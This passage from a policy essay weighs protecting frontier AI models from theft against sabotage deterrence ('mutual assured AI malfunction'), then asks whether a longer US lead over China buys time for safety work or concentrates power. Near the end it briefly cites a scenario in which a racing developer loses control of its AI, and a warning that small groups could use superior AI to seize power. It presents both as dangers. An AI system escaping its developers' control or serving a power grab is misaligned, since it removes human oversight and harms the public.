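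None of these controls stops a thief who breaks into a developer's network. They can limit distillation, but resellers were already helping Chinese companies get around Anthropic's own ban on sales to China.

### Threats and punishment

The aim of deterrence is to make theft not worth attempting. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it authorized sanctions for such theft. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking.

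The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by Chinese groups had dropped sharply. But the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that China's reorganisation of its military had also contributed. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Pressure may have reduced theft for a few years, but didn't end it.

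Punishment deters theft only if the victim notices the theft and can trace it. If investigators can trace one theft in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the thief's gain. That is hard to achieve when the thief is stealing an advanced AI model and works for a foreign government that won't hand anyone over. An employee who lives in the United States, as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding did, is easier to deter.

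In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss a much more drastic threat, sabotage by rival states. They argue that no major state would let a rival control AI far beyond human ability, because that rival could then dominate everyone else. A state that saw another attempting this would launch covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, perhaps bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

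This is an odd way for a leader to protect its lead, since the leader's own project would face sabotage first. The threat of sabotage would limit how far ahead anyone dared to go. A leader could also threaten to sabotage a thief's data centres, but it would have to detect the theft and act before the thief copied the model elsewhere.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. Researchers at RAND object that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, while this plan calls for attacking first, in peacetime, on uncertain evidence about a computer program. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the main warning sign, AI rapidly improving itself, may be hard to see and come too late to act on. States would therefore have to agree on earlier and clearer limits.

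The threat of sabotage also conflicts with security, because it works best if each side can see what the other is building, and RAND's highest security level is meant to prevent that. A leader that hid its work perfectly could make a nervous rival assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that states would want to sabotage a dangerous project whether or not anyone wrote the doctrine down, so discussing the rules openly is safer. That argument supports negotiating inspections, but it doesn't make a mistaken attack on a data centre any less likely.

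### Is a longer lead worth having?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy American lead would provide the margin needed to make advanced AI safe. By the earlier calculation, a leader six months ahead of a rival moving at 70 per cent of its pace could stop for about eight and a half months before the rival caught up. It could instead slow down by 30 per cent and stay six months ahead.

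Theft would take away much of that time. If the rival could steal the leader's current model and get it working in three months, the leader could stop for only three months. So people who want time for safety work have a strong reason to want good security, even if they don't care which country wins.

The time helps only if the leader spends it on safety. A company with American competitors a month behind may feel unable to stop, however far behind China is. *AI 2027* has two endings that depend on this choice. In one, the leading company slows down and makes its AI safer, and in the other it keeps racing and loses control of its AI.

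Others reject the idea that anyone can win an AI race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will reproduce whatever the leader builds. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That example also supports the case for security, because without espionage the monopoly might have lasted six or seven years. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* favors talks between the two governments to end an escalating contest.

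Secrecy could make the race either safer or more dangerous. Outsiders have a harder time checking a secretive developer's safety claims, and rivals may not learn how to make their own models safer. But secrecy may also make the teams more careful, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race. A developer could try to publish its safety methods while keeping its training methods secret, but some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are both.

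The remaining worry is that a large lead concentrates power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people who control far superior AI could use it to seize a country, since they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns of a more immediate danger, that governments could use limits on access as political leverage over companies and other countries. On this view, the spread of AI capabilities is a protection, and a rival only a few months behind keeps the leader in check.

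But diffusion also gives criminals better hacking tools, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. So how long a lead someone wants depends largely on whether they fear the leader more than they fear everyone else who would get the technology. Theft is a poor way to settle the question because it passes the leader's capability to whoever is best at stealing, without the safeguards or public scrutiny that might come with a deliberate decision to share it.
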